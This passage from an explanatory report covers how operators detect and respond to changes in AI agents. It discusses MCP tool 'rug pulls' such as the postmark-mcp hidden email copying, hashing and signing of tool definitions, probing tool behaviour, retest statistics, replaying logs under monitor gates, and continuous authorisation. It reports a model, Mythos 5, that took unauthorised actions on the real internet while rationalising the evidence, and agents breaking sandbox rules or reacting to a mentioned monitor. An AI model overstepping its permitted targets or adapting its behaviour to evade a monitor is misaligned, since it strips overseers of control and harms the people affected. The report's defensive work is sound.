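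Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had repeatedly described the real internet as part of the simulation. In a September follow-up, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. Making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

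Anthropic's pre-release audits of the model had not shown that the problem was this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted targets. Anthropic has since added one. So the first review of the model had failed, as had the first review of the environment. A separate incident supports this reading. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a hidden connection could not explain the behaviour.

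## How often agents' tools change and how changes are detected

Many agents get their tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A supplier can change a tool at any time, even right after an operator reviews it. In 2026, researchers began to measure how often this happens, though most of their data comes from public listings rather than the tools themselves.

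### How a tool definition reaches the model

A supplier publishes or runs an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. The agent's software contains a client, which connects to the server. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, describe what happens next:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server replies with a tool definition for each one, consisting of a name, a description in ordinary language and the format of the inputs.
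3. The agent's software adds these definitions to the text that the model reads.
4. The model picks a tool by its description and fills in the inputs.
5. The client may ask the user for permission, for example if the tool is new to that user.
6. The client sends the call to the server, which runs its own code and returns the result.

The model receives a tool's definition but not its code. The definition of the office agent's email tool might contain the name "send_email", a sentence about sending messages, and fields for the address and text, but the code could do something quite different.

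A tool's description also affects what the agent does. If the supplier added "always explain the reason for the message" to the email tool's description, the agent might start telling colleagues about medical appointments, even though the tool's code had not changed.

### Approval of a name

Bhatt and colleagues point out that clients typically remember an approval by the tool's name, or only for the current session. Clients do not usually fetch the full definition again before each call and compare it with the approved one, so the supplier can change what an approved name refers to.

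Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a supplier deliberately turns an approved tool against its users. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists it among 38 threats to MCP systems, and includes only attacks that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in real use.

In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported a hidden change in postmark-mcp, a third-party package that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. According to Koi, fifteen versions had worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. The emails still arrived, so users had no obvious reason to look at the package again.

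### Change notices in the current protocol

Under the current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, a server that supports change notices is recommended but not required to send one when its list of tools changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To receive these notices, the client has to open a subscription and request them, because a server must not send any type of notice that the client has not requested.

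A notice signals only that the list has changed, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one to find out how. The client can also miss a notice. According to Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions*, a dropped connection does not reopen automatically in the project's Python library, and the server does not resend notices that the client missed. A server built with the PHP library does not automatically send notices to clients that use older versions of the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*. Some clients may also ignore the notices they receive. In *MCP*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's user forum, users complained that the editor did not act on notices during a session, though a forum thread is weak evidence.

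According to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol, the July revision also requires every tool list to include a limit on how long a client may treat its copy as fresh. The limit is mainly meant to reduce repeated requests, but it also gives the client a regular occasion to fetch the definitions and compare them. The supplier chooses the limit, so an operator worried about changes may want to check more often.

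Both features rely on the supplier's co-operation, and both concern tool definitions. New code could easily send a hidden copy of an email without changing those definitions, and the server would then have no change to its tool list to announce.

### Three measurements from 2026

The official MCP registry is a public directory of servers. A server's record contains a description of at most 100 characters and either the location of a package to install or an endpoint, the web address of a server that the supplier runs. It does not contain the tool definitions.

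*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) and *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied this registry. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) called working tools repeatedly and compared the replies.

| Study | What it followed | Period | What counted as a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | 19,099 servers in the registry | 89 days to 28 July 2026 | Any difference in the registry record | 11.9% changed within 30 days |
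| Kraishan | 8,900 servers with at least two published versions | Up to 11 months, to August 2026 | A different description, package or endpoint | 51.1% changed; 4.2% moved their endpoint to another host |
| Chen and colleagues | 59 read-only tools on 16 working servers | 11 weeks | Replies that differed by more than the tool's normal variation | 7 tools changed |

Bharti worked from 120 saved copies of the registry. On a typical day, about 1.47% of the records changed. After 30 days, the share of servers that had changed was a third of the 35.8% that compounding this daily rate would give (1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰).

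Compounding the daily rate overestimates how many servers will change because it assumes that changes are spread evenly across servers. Suppose a registry has 100 servers, and one of them changes every day while the rest never do. The daily rate is 1%, so compounding predicts that 26 servers will have changed after 30 days, when only one has. Changes in the MCP registry were less concentrated than this, but three-quarters of the servers never changed during the study, and the 5% that changed most often produced 61% of all changes.

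New servers change more often than old ones. Among servers Bharti followed for at least ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. An operator who adopts a newly listed server can expect more changes than the 11.9% figure implies.

The 30-day figure looks fairly solid, because the rates for three separate 30-day periods were similar, at 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. Bharti also reports that 19.1% of servers changed within 89 days, but treats this as a rough trend because the figure relies on the registry's early months. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who has corrected five claims from the first version.

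In Kraishan's census, the most common change was a new description, which affected 36.4% of the servers with several versions. Kraishan counts 40.6% of these servers as having made a "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. This category includes every reworded description, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

The 370 servers that moved their endpoint to a different host are more worrying, because a user's data may now go to a computer owned by a different company, and the protocol does not notify users who have already installed the server. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

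Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness. Kraishan suggests that both may come from careless development. However, an automated scanner found the weaknesses, and only 56% of the sample Kraishan checked by hand were real. The same scanner found no obvious hidden instructions to the model in the tool descriptions of the 14,353 servers whose code it could read. It could have missed disguised instructions, but the obvious form of this attack appears to be rare in the registry.

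Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared. Kraishan infers from this that a typical user's review was out of date the same day, but that does not follow, because the registry does not record when anyone installed a server. Someone who installed one a month after it appeared would have reviewed a version that already included those early changes.

### Why 11.9% and 51.1% do not conflict

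The two researchers' figures differ mainly in which servers they count. Bharti's 11.9% is a share of all the servers listed at the start of a 30-day period. Kraishan's 51.1% is a share of the servers that had published at least two versions, which leaves out more than half of the registry. If servers with a single version count as unchanged, Kraishan's figure falls to 4,547 out of 21,643, or 21%.

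Kraishan's records also go back as far as September 2025, so many servers had much longer than 30 days to change. The records include the first days after a server appeared, when changes are most common, while Bharti's figure leaves out servers that joined during the 30 days.

Neither study observed what the tools did. A server could change its tools every day without changing its registry record, and Bharti would count it among the three-quarters that never changed. As with a list of the equipment on a site, a new registry entry shows that something has changed, but an old entry does not show that the server's tools still work as they did.

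### Changed replies under the same version number

Chen and colleagues recorded how 59 live tools replied to a fixed set of calls, then repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. They repeated each call three times at the start to allow for normal variation in the replies. Seven tools changed by more than this normal variation, although the servers' version numbers stayed the same.

Three of the seven reported the weather, so their replies would be expected to change. Another recommended pages of documentation for Amazon's cloud service. Its replies differed more and more from the originals, and by day 55 they had reached the maximum difference on the researchers' measure.

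The last three changed after the researchers reinstalled some of the servers at the same versions. These servers used a shared toolkit that accepted a wide range of versions of an input-checking library. The reinstallation apparently picked up a different version of that library, and the wording of the tools' error messages changed. This did no harm, but a reinstallation could change something more important in the same way.

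Seven out of 59 is 11.9%, which matches Bharti's figure only by coincidence, since the two studies measured different things. Without the weather tools, the share is about 7%. The sample is small, and it is probably safer than average because the researchers chose free, read-only tools and considered the publisher's reputation. Ten of the tools that looked stable had answered every call with an error, so their unchanged replies are weak evidence of stability. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the changes.

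### Fixing versions and hashing definitions

The simplest protection is to pin the software to one version, so that it does not update until somebody has reviewed the new one. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden copies, at least until they chose to upgrade. But an operator who stays on an old version misses security fixes.

As the reinstalled servers show, the operator also has to fix the versions of the libraries that the package depends on. Programmers can do this with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every library. Neither measure helps with a tool that the supplier runs on its own computers, because the supplier decides which code runs there. Kraishan recommends that clients at least record the host where they first found a tool and warn the user if the host changes.

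A client can also check whether a tool's definition has changed. When the user approves the tool, the client stores a hash of the definition, a short code that will almost certainly be different if even one character of the text changes. Before a later call, it fetches the definition again and compares the new hash with the stored one. This would catch the new sentence in the email tool's description.

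The two hashes have to be calculated in the same way. One of Bharti's checks produced 34 false alarms among 781 apparent changes because one program had removed blank spaces before hashing and the other had not. The July revision of MCP makes this easier by recommending that servers list their tools in a consistent order. An operator should also keep the approved text so that a reviewer can see what changed, because different hashes show only that something did.

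Hashing a tool's definition misses any change to the code behind it if the definition stays the same. Chen and colleagues tested copied tools with identical descriptions but altered behaviour, and comparing definitions could not distinguish the copies from the originals.

### Signed definitions and renewed consent

Bhatt and colleagues propose ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, to tie an approval to an exact definition from a known supplier. The supplier signs each definition with a secret cryptographic key, and the definition includes a version number and the permissions that the tool needs. The client then does the following:

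- If the signature is invalid, it rejects the tool.
- If the version is new, it asks the user to approve the tool again.
- If the version is the same but the text is different, it reports possible tampering and asks for approval.
- If the supplier offers an older version than the approved one, it follows a policy that the operator has chosen.

ETDI works well against impostors. The developer who published postmark-mcp could not have signed a definition with Postmark's key, so a client that accepted only Postmark's signature would have rejected the package from the start.

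ETDI is much weaker when the legitimate supplier makes a harmful change, because the supplier can sign that too. Bhatt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that users approve for changing their desktop picture. The supplier later alters the code so that it also searches their documents for financial information and uploads what it finds, without changing the tool's name or version number. ETDI requires a new version for any change in what the tool does, but the client cannot see the code, so a dishonest supplier can break this rule.

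The proposal partly addresses this by letting a definition include a hash of the technical description of the service behind the tool. A supplier that changed the description would have to issue a new version. But the wallpaper tool could upload files while still accepting the same inputs and returning the same picture, so the description might not need to change either.

Renewed consent also depends on users reading what they approve. Shen and colleagues list consent fatigue, where people approve requests without reading them, as a separate threat. If users have to approve every new version of every tool, many will probably stop reading. Showing them the old and new text side by side would help, as would letting an administrator handle changes that affect the whole office.

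### Comparing an agent's declared powers

Checking each tool can miss changes the operator's own staff make, such as removing the need for employee approval of emails to people outside the company. Dutta and Moharir's inventory, AgentRiskBOM, can reveal such a change because it covers approval steps as well as tools. It can also store hashes of the agent's instructions and each tool's description.

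A comparison of two inventories depends on accurate entries, and it can also miss a change when an entry is marked "unknown". AgentRiskBOM allows this, which is sensible when a supplier will not disclose something, but if an entry is unknown in both versions, the comparison shows no difference even if something has changed. The comparison would also have missed the change to postmark-mcp, which was always supposed to send email and so needed no new permission to send each message to one more address.

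### Testing what a tool does

Chen and colleagues' method, ProbeID, checks a tool's behaviour directly. When the operator first approves a tool, the program sends it up to 512 test calls and stores the replies, leaving out details that always vary, such as the time of the reply. Later, it repeats a random selection of the test calls and compares the new replies with the stored ones. If they differ too much, the program doesn't use the tool.

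The number of probes matters most when a change affects only a few inputs. If a deterministic tool gives different answers to a fraction *φ* of inputs after a change, the chance that at least one of *m* random probes reveals the change is 1 − (1 − *φ*)*ᵐ*. For a change that affects one input in twenty, 32 probes give a chance of about 81%. But some tools give varying replies, so the program has to tolerate small differences. In a further experiment, changes that affected one input in twenty went undetected on 14 of 22 tools, even with the full set of probes.

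The researchers also tested the method on an agent that carried out 16 tasks. They replaced the agent's four servers with altered copies that had the same names and definitions but sometimes gave wrong answers.

| Check before using a tool | Wrong answers the agent received | Tasks affected | Probe calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Up to 512 probes, partial differences scored | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
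| Up to 32 probes, replies must match exactly | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

Exact matching did about as well as the more elaborate comparison and used one-fifteenth as many probe calls. It suits tools such as calculators, which should always return the same answer to the same input, but it would constantly raise alarms with a weather service. Neither check refused a tool when the researchers used the genuine servers.

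The benchmark's own scoring counted every task as a success, with or without the wrong answers, so an operator who watched only the success rate would not have noticed them.

The remaining wrong answers came from two tools that the probes did not test properly. One performed calculations on a stored table of numbers, but the probes used tables that did not exist, so the genuine tool and the altered copy gave the same response. The other converted several measurements at once, and the program could generate only seven different probes for it, none of which tested the altered conversions. More probes of the same kind would not have helped, but a person who knew how the agent used these tools could have written better ones.

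Exact matching was less successful on real tools. It refused only three of the seven tools that had changed over the eleven weeks. Three of the four it accepted had just one recorded probe, too few for the program to refuse anything.

ProbeID also depends on the tool having been trustworthy when the operator recorded its replies, and it cannot detect effects that do not appear in a reply. Postmark-mcp could return the same confirmation whether or not it sent a hidden copy of an email. A tester would have to run the tool in an isolated environment and inspect the outgoing mail to find the copy. A tool like this needs isolation anyway, because each probe would otherwise send a real email. For tools that alter data, Chen and colleagues recommend an environment that the tester can reset, or a test mode that makes no real changes.

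### Which servers to recheck

A company that reviews thousands of servers cannot repeat every review each day. A few servers account for most of the changes, so rechecking those first seems efficient. Bharti tested this by ranking servers by their past changes, selecting the top 5%, and checking which servers changed later.

When the ranking used past changes to descriptions, it caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. Past changes did help predict future ones. Among servers present throughout the study, 13.8% of those that changed their description in the first half did so again in the second, against 2.8% of the others. But very few servers had changed their description before. In one test, only 613 of 12,193 had, just enough to fill the 609 places in the top 5% of the ranking. Any servers added to a longer list would have been chosen more or less arbitrarily.

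The ranking also cannot include servers created after it was made, which were roughly half of all the servers whose descriptions changed. When these are counted, the top 5% of the ranking included only about 9% to 12% of the servers that changed.

Bharti recommends storing a hash of the description with each review and repeating the review as soon as the hash changes. For the whole registry, that meant about 39 reviews a day in July 2026. A regular sweep of every server would catch anything the hash check missed, but it would require about 2,700 reviews a day if done weekly or 630 if done monthly. Plants similarly combine change reviews with scheduled revalidation.

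Bharti's own review service shows why expiry dates are not enough. Of its 18,543 current verdicts on servers, 747 referred to descriptions that the suppliers had replaced, but only 13 of these had passed their expiry date. About half of the 747 were wrong from the start because the service used an outdated copy of the registry. It no longer reviews copies more than 24 hours old. Outsiders cannot check these figures because Bharti has not released the service's records.

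All this applies to short public descriptions. An operator whose agent has twenty tools can hash their full definitions every time the agent connects, so it doesn't need to rank the tools. When a definition changes, the operator can decide how much of the agent's review to redo. Ranking is useful again for checks that need many calls, such as probing, which can take hundreds per tool. For those checks, the harm a tool could do is probably a better guide than how often it has changed. The office should test its email tool before its weather tool, even if the weather tool's replies change every day.

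## Deciding how much of an agent's review to repeat

After detecting a change, the operator can leave the existing review as it is, retest part of the agent, or review the whole agent again. Plant staff make a similar choice when they decide which nodes of a HAZOP to reopen. Agents are cheaper to test than plants but harder to divide into parts, because one model processes every instruction and determines every action.

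### No retest, a targeted retest or a full review

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends testing an agent after any change to its components, such as its prompt, knowledge base, tools or model. The tests can focus on the changed component and its interactions with the rest of the system. A reasonable exception is a change that affects neither the text the model receives, nor what the agent can do, nor who uses it. For the office agent, the choices might look like this:

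| Invented change | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The logs move to a larger disk | No retest | The agent works as before; someone only has to check that logging still works |
| The calendar tool starts returning the location of each meeting | Targeted retest | A private location could reach the email tool |
| The model's supplier retires it and the operator chooses another | Full review | Every earlier test result came from the old model |
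| The personnel department starts using the agent | Full review | The users, the data and the worst possible accident are all different |

Prompt changes are hard to place in this scheme. A sentence meant to make emails friendlier may also affect how the agent handles a malicious invitation, so testing only the emails could miss the problem. A standard set of tests helps catch such side effects. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a "frozen" set that covers the main tasks and past failures. These tests run automatically after any change to the model version, prompt templates or search ranking, and after major updates to the documents the system searches. Answers can be worded differently from earlier results, but the tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive information.

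Such a set takes little effort to use and is a minimum for almost every change. It cannot replace a new analysis, because it was written before the change and could not have been designed with the new hazard in mind.

A new model justifies a full review because nobody can reliably predict which cases it will get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) used six benchmarks to examine five updates within model families and the larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Even when an update raised the average score, the new model could get questions wrong that the old model had answered correctly. None of the warning signs tested, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, worked for every kind of task. The study covered models answering questions, not agents, but prediction is unlikely to be easier for agents because they make many decisions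 in a row.

### Why a new tool cannot be tested alone

Besides the ten new pairs, an eleventh tool adds hundreds or thousands of longer sequences. If the agent can call its tools in any order and repeat them, the number of three-call sequences rises from 10³ = 1,000 to 11³ = 1,331, and the number of four-call sequences rises from 10,000 to 14,641. Running each of the 4,641 new four-call sequences 300 times would take about 1.4 million runs.

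Most of these sequences are harmless, and the reviewer can find the more dangerous ones by tracing what the new tool takes in and passes on. If the new tool posts text on the company's public website and only three of the ten existing tools read private information, the reviewer should start by pairing the new tool with each of those three. The reviewer should then check sequences in which another tool carries private information from one of the three to the new tool, for example by saving an appointment as a note. If the new tool instead reads outside web pages, the reviewer should start with the tools that could carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a page.

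Testing each part separately is not enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* explains that parts engineers have verified individually can fail together because their assumptions conflict. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured a related effect with two copies of one agent. The first copy worked on a computing task for up to seven steps. The second then took over the same files for up to eight more steps, without seeing the first copy's conversation. The rules forbade actions such as accessing the network and changing files outside the working folders.

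The second copy broke the rules in 11.5% of 1,600 relays, compared with 17.8% when it started the same tasks with clean files. The clean-file test therefore overestimated the rate here, though it could have underestimated it on other tasks. Starting the second copy from a saved version of the first copy's files gave about 11.8%, much closer to the rate in the real relays.

Failures also tended to occur together. The first copy broke the rules in 16.9% of relays and the second in 11.5%. If these failures had been independent, both copies would have broken the rules in about 1.9% of relays. Both did so in 8.5%, probably in part because some tasks made both copies more likely to break the rules. An operator who relied on the second copy to make up for the first one's failures would have been far too confident.

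### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a retest produces no failures in *n* independent runs. If the agent really fails at a rate *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean runs | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 1,000 requests |
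|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

An agent that fails almost one time in ten could still complete thirty runs without a failure. A limit of 1% on the failure rate may be good enough for a mistake that staff can correct, such as a wrong meeting time, but probably not for an email that reveals a medical appointment.

Requiring a perfect result also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time is well within a 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. The operator could decide in advance to allow one failure, which raises the number of runs needed for the same limit to about 473.

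The decision has to come before testing, because repeated attempts weaken the test. Suppose staff adjust a prompt after each failed test and try again, but every version still fails 1% of the time. Each version has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 40%.

Detecting a small deterioration takes even more runs. If the old version fails 1% of the time and the new one 2%, the operator needs about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard 5% significance test.

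These figures hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred runs of the same calendar clash show only how the agent handles that clash. The figures are also a poor guide to the risk from deliberate attacks, since an attacker who finds the one request in a thousand that works can send it repeatedly.

### Tests grouped by hazard and replayed failures

Software engineers call it regression testing when they repeat old tests to check that a change has not broken something. In ordinary software, one newly failed test usually means that something is broken. In an agent it may be chance, while an average over all the tests may hide a serious problem. Suppose an operator has 900 tests of ordinary scheduling and 100 of confidential appointments:

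| Tests | Passed before update | Passed after update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scheduling | 810 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Confidential appointments | 98 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| All | 90.8% | 93.5% |

The overall score improves, but the agent now mishandles ten times as many confidential appointments.

Earlier work recommends judging a change by "slices", groups of related tests on which the system should do equally well. *CASPER* (2026) builds on that work and proposes an automated way to choose which slices to rerun first after a change. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, group tests by the risks of a particular use. The operator writes down how the model may behave, tests each risk category separately, and blocks an update that falls below the required standard. In exploratory trials on several model versions, these focused tests revealed deteriorations that did not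 show in the overall scores. But the operator can block an update only if it can keep using the old version or switch the agent off. A supplier that changes a hosted model without notice usually leaves the operator no way to return to the old version.

After a real failure, an operator wants a test that reproduces it. Running the agent again often won't reproduce the failure, because the model may choose different words and the data behind its tools may have changed. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, record each model call, tool call and routing decision. To test new code, they run it at a few chosen points and take all the other results from the record.

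Suppose the shop's agent paid the same refund twice because the surrounding code did not check for an earlier payment. An engineer adds the check, then tests it by running that part of the code live with the recorded model replies. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and it needs no new model call.

Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded failures, which is a small sample. Replaying everything from the record gave identical results in 20 repetitions. The tests with live code caught all six original failures and accepted the repairs and harmless edits. They also caught deliberately damaged versions of the repairs that a test relying entirely on recorded results could not catch. The method has a safeguard that counts how often the code makes each kind of call, but it cannot detect two calls swapping places. A recorded reply shows only what the old model did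 with the old prompt, so the method suits changes to the code around the model better than changes to the model itself.

### Replaying old runs under a new rule

An operator may have thousands of records of an agent from before a change, and Zhao and colleagues work out how much the operator can learn from them about the changed agent. In their main example, a second model, the monitor, scores the risk of each tool call that a coding agent proposes, and a gate allows or blocks the call based on that score. The current gate allows every call, and the operator is considering a stricter one. A stopping gate would end the episode (one recorded run) at the first call that scores above a threshold. A retry gate would refuse the call and let the agent try something else.

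The method applies the new rule to each recorded episode, one step at a time, until the old and new rules give different decisions. This puts every episode into one of three groups:

- **Agree:** the decisions never differ, so the recorded outcome still applies.
- **Stop:** the new rule ends the episode. The record shows any harm up to that point, and the operator has to declare what happens after the stop.
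- **Continue:** the agent carries on after a different decision, so the rest of the record no longer applies.

The probability of harm after the change is the sum of the harm in the three groups, each counted as a share of all episodes. In symbols:

P₁(H) = P₀(H and agree) + E₀[b(h) × 1(stop)] + P₁(H and continue)

P₀ is a probability and E₀ is an average for the current system, and P₁ is a probability for the changed system. H means that harm occurs, and h is the history of an episode up to the stop. The operator declares b(h), the probability that an episode with this history includes harm, counting harm already done. 1(stop) equals 1 for stopped episodes and 0 for the rest. Old records and b(h) are enough to calculate the first two parts. The third depends on how the changed system behaves, so it needs new evidence.

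Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented four-step episode whose risk scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate with a threshold of 0.94 allows the first two steps and blocks the third. If the gate ends the episode there, it would prevent harm in the fourth step but not in the second. A log that records only that the episode caused harm does not show in which step the harm occurred. If the gate instead lets the agent retry, the agent has to respond to a refusal that did not occur in the recorded run, so the log can only be used to set limits on what might follow.

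Using one log of 300 episodes that recorded when each harm occurred, the researchers could show with 95% confidence that a stopping gate would keep the harm rate to 6.4% or less. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could show was 15.9%. Collecting more episodes without timing would not solve this, so the operator has to design the log to record it before the answer is needed.

### Three assumptions behind the replay

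Replay assumes that everything the new gate leaves in place, including the model, the tools and the users, behaves as it did in the log. A supplier that updates a tool without notice breaks this assumption, which is one more reason to check for such changes.

Reusing the old log also assumes that the agent does not anticipate the change. Zhao and colleagues tested this by mentioning the gate in the agent's prompt. The gate then stopped 181 of 400 episodes, compared with 153 of 400 without the mention. There were ten harmful episodes in each case. The agent may have reacted to the prospect of being stopped, or the extra text may have affected it in some other way. Either way, the old log gave the wrong stopping rate.

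The third assumption is that a stopped episode is a failed task that causes no further harm. This is reasonable in a sandbox, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave it unusable. In a log of 1,000 episodes, the predicted harm rate was 3.9%, and the gate would have stopped 37.2% of episodes before any harm. If a fraction *p* of those stops later caused harm, the total harm rate would be 0.039 + 0.372*p*, which reaches 10% when about one stop in six causes harm. The log contains no stops, so it provides no evidence of whether that is likely.

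### What 7,200 recorded episodes could not settle

In the largest experiment, Zhao and colleagues recorded 7,200 episodes without a gate and used them to assess two retry gates. They decided in advance to approve a gate only if 95% confidence limits showed harm of at most 25% and task success of at least 37%. These thresholds are lenient because the sandbox counted any broken rule as harm and the tasks were hard for the agent.

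| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a blocked call | 1,032 (14%) | 2,929 (41%) |
| Harm according to the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm after rerunning blocked episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision after reruns and in live tests | Refuse | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide either gate, because both ranges include 25%. The log is consistent with an agent that gives up after a refusal, which gives the lower end of each range, and with one that breaks the rules whenever it gets another chance, which gives the upper end.

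The researchers narrowed the range by restarting each blocked episode from a copy of the sandbox, which they had saved before every step with a high risk score. They refused the blocked call and let the agent continue. For gate 2, the 4,271 episodes without a blocked call included 387 harmful ones. The gate blocked another 92 episodes at the last step, and 23 of these had already caused harm. The other 2,837 continued, and 730 were harmful. The overall share of harmful episodes is (387 + 23 + 730)/7,200, or 15.8%.

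A simpler calculation that treats every refusal as a stop would have given the wrong answer. It puts gate 1's harm at 24.5%, just inside the limit, because it leaves out whatever the agent does after a refusal.

The reruns slightly underestimated harm in all four experiments of this kind, with live harm rates 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher. An imperfect saved copy can matter more when the decision is close. If 40% of episodes continue, and faults in the copies change the outcome of 5% of the reruns, the predicted harm could be off by as much as 0.40 × 0.05, or two percentage points. That would be the whole margin if the prediction were two points below the limit. The researchers checked that the files matched, but a real agent may also depend on outside services that nobody can restore.

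The reruns save money only if the log already exists. For both gates, they used 31,706 calls to the agent, or 15% of the calls in the full live tests. The researchers later calculated that a smaller live test, large enough to reach both decisions nine times out of ten, would have needed about twice as many calls as the reruns. But making the log had taken another 102,779 calls, so an operator that had to create one for this purpose would need more than twice as many calls as the smaller live test.

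Replay did not help with a new model. In a test with the same inputs and random seeds, the original model reproduced all 99 recorded episodes, while its replacement reproduced none. The original model reproduced only two when run with different low-level code, and only one at a different numerical precision. By the 3/*n* rule, none out of 99 puts the share of reproducible episodes below about 3%; the paper gives 3.7% because it uses a stricter, two-sided calculation. A different sequence of actions isn't necessarily more harmful, but the operator can no longer tell the outcome from the old log and needs new runs from the start.

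The method is therefore better suited to changes in the controls around an agent than to changes of model. The experiments also used only honest agents from one family of fairly small models, in a coding sandbox and a simulated airline booking system. An agent trying to get around the gate might respond very differently to a refusal.

### Reducing an agent's authority when its evidence no longer applies

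Retesting takes time, and the agent may keep working in the meantime. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that adjusts what an agent may do as the evidence for its safety changes. It works roughly as follows:

1. The person or organisation responsible sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, such as $10,000 per order for a trading agent.
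2. The software keeps a list of test results and other evidence, with the conditions under which each item applies.
3. When something changes, it follows recorded links to the evidence that might be affected, and sets aside anything that has expired or no longer applies.
4. It works out which safety claims the remaining evidence supports.
5. A policy turns those claims into the agent's current authority, which can never exceed the ceiling.

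The third step separates two ways evidence can fail. When the operator installs a new model, a good test of the old one remains accurate but does not apply to the new one. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent has not changed, for example because the market has become more volatile than it was in the tests.

Shajari calls a change "authorization-relevant" if it could affect the evidence, the claims, the policy or the conditions for a particular action. It is "authority-material" only if the software re-evaluates the agent's authority and gets a different result. These examples adapt ones in the paper:

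| Change | Could it matter? | Does the agent's authority change? |
|---|---|---|
| The account balance falls | Not unless the evidence or policy depends on it | No, although the agent may be unable to afford some orders |
| A compliance officer withdraws approval for one $8,000 order | Yes | No, the $10,000 limit remains |
| A less-tested model replaces the old one | Yes | Yes, the agent may only analyse and recommend |
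| The market becomes more volatile than in the tests | Yes | Yes, the agent may only make simulated trades under $1,000, with human approval |

This distinction avoids unnecessary restrictions, since many changes need another review but only some justify taking away the agent's authority. When new evidence supports the missing claims, the software can restore that authority up to the ceiling.

The proposal also prevents queued actions from going through based on evidence that no longer applies. Every change in authority increases a counter, the authority epoch, and each approval carries the epoch in which the software issued it. Suppose the software approves an order under epoch 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. The last checkpoint then rejects the order, and the agent has to request approval again.

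The counter leaves some gaps. In the compliance example, the agent's overall authority stays the same, so the epoch does too. Rejecting that order requires a second version number, which Shajari describes but has not built. There is another gap if authority changes after the last check but before the broker accepts the order. Closing it may require the broker's own system to take part in the check. The counter is also rather imprecise, because any change in authority invalidates all the agent's waiting actions, including unrelated ones.

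Shajari tested a prototype only in simulated trading scenarios, with a local checkpoint in front of a simulated broker. The tests included reducing and restoring authority, ignoring irrelevant changes and rejecting outdated orders. They show that the software can follow its rules in these scenarios, but not that it would prevent losses in a real market or harm in another field.

### Evidence, cost and blind spots

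| | AGENT-RISK | Continuous authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| What it determines | How much harm a proposed change would cause | What the agent may do now |
| Evidence needed | Detailed logs, including the timing of harm, and saved copies for reruns | Test results with stated conditions, links between evidence and claims, and a policy |
| Main costs | Storage and reruns | Maintaining the links and policy, and work the agent cannot do while its authority is reduced |
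| Blind spots | Undeclared changes, agents that react to the new rule, and harm after a stop | Changes that nobody notices or has linked to the evidence, and actions past the last checkpoint |
| Tested in | A coding sandbox and simulated airline bookings | Simulated trading |

The first method needs a lot of storage. The saved copies in the large experiment took up 441 gigabytes, although the researchers later calculated that 173 gigabytes would have been enough to measure harm. The second method's links need the same upkeep as those in a safety case, and a missing link is just as easy to overlook.

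The methods could also support each other. Continuous authorisation needs test results before it can restore authority, but it does not specify how many runs are enough. AGENT-RISK could supply some of those results when the change is a new gate. In turn, the monitoring that continuous authorisation requires could show that a tool had changed and a replay was no longer valid.

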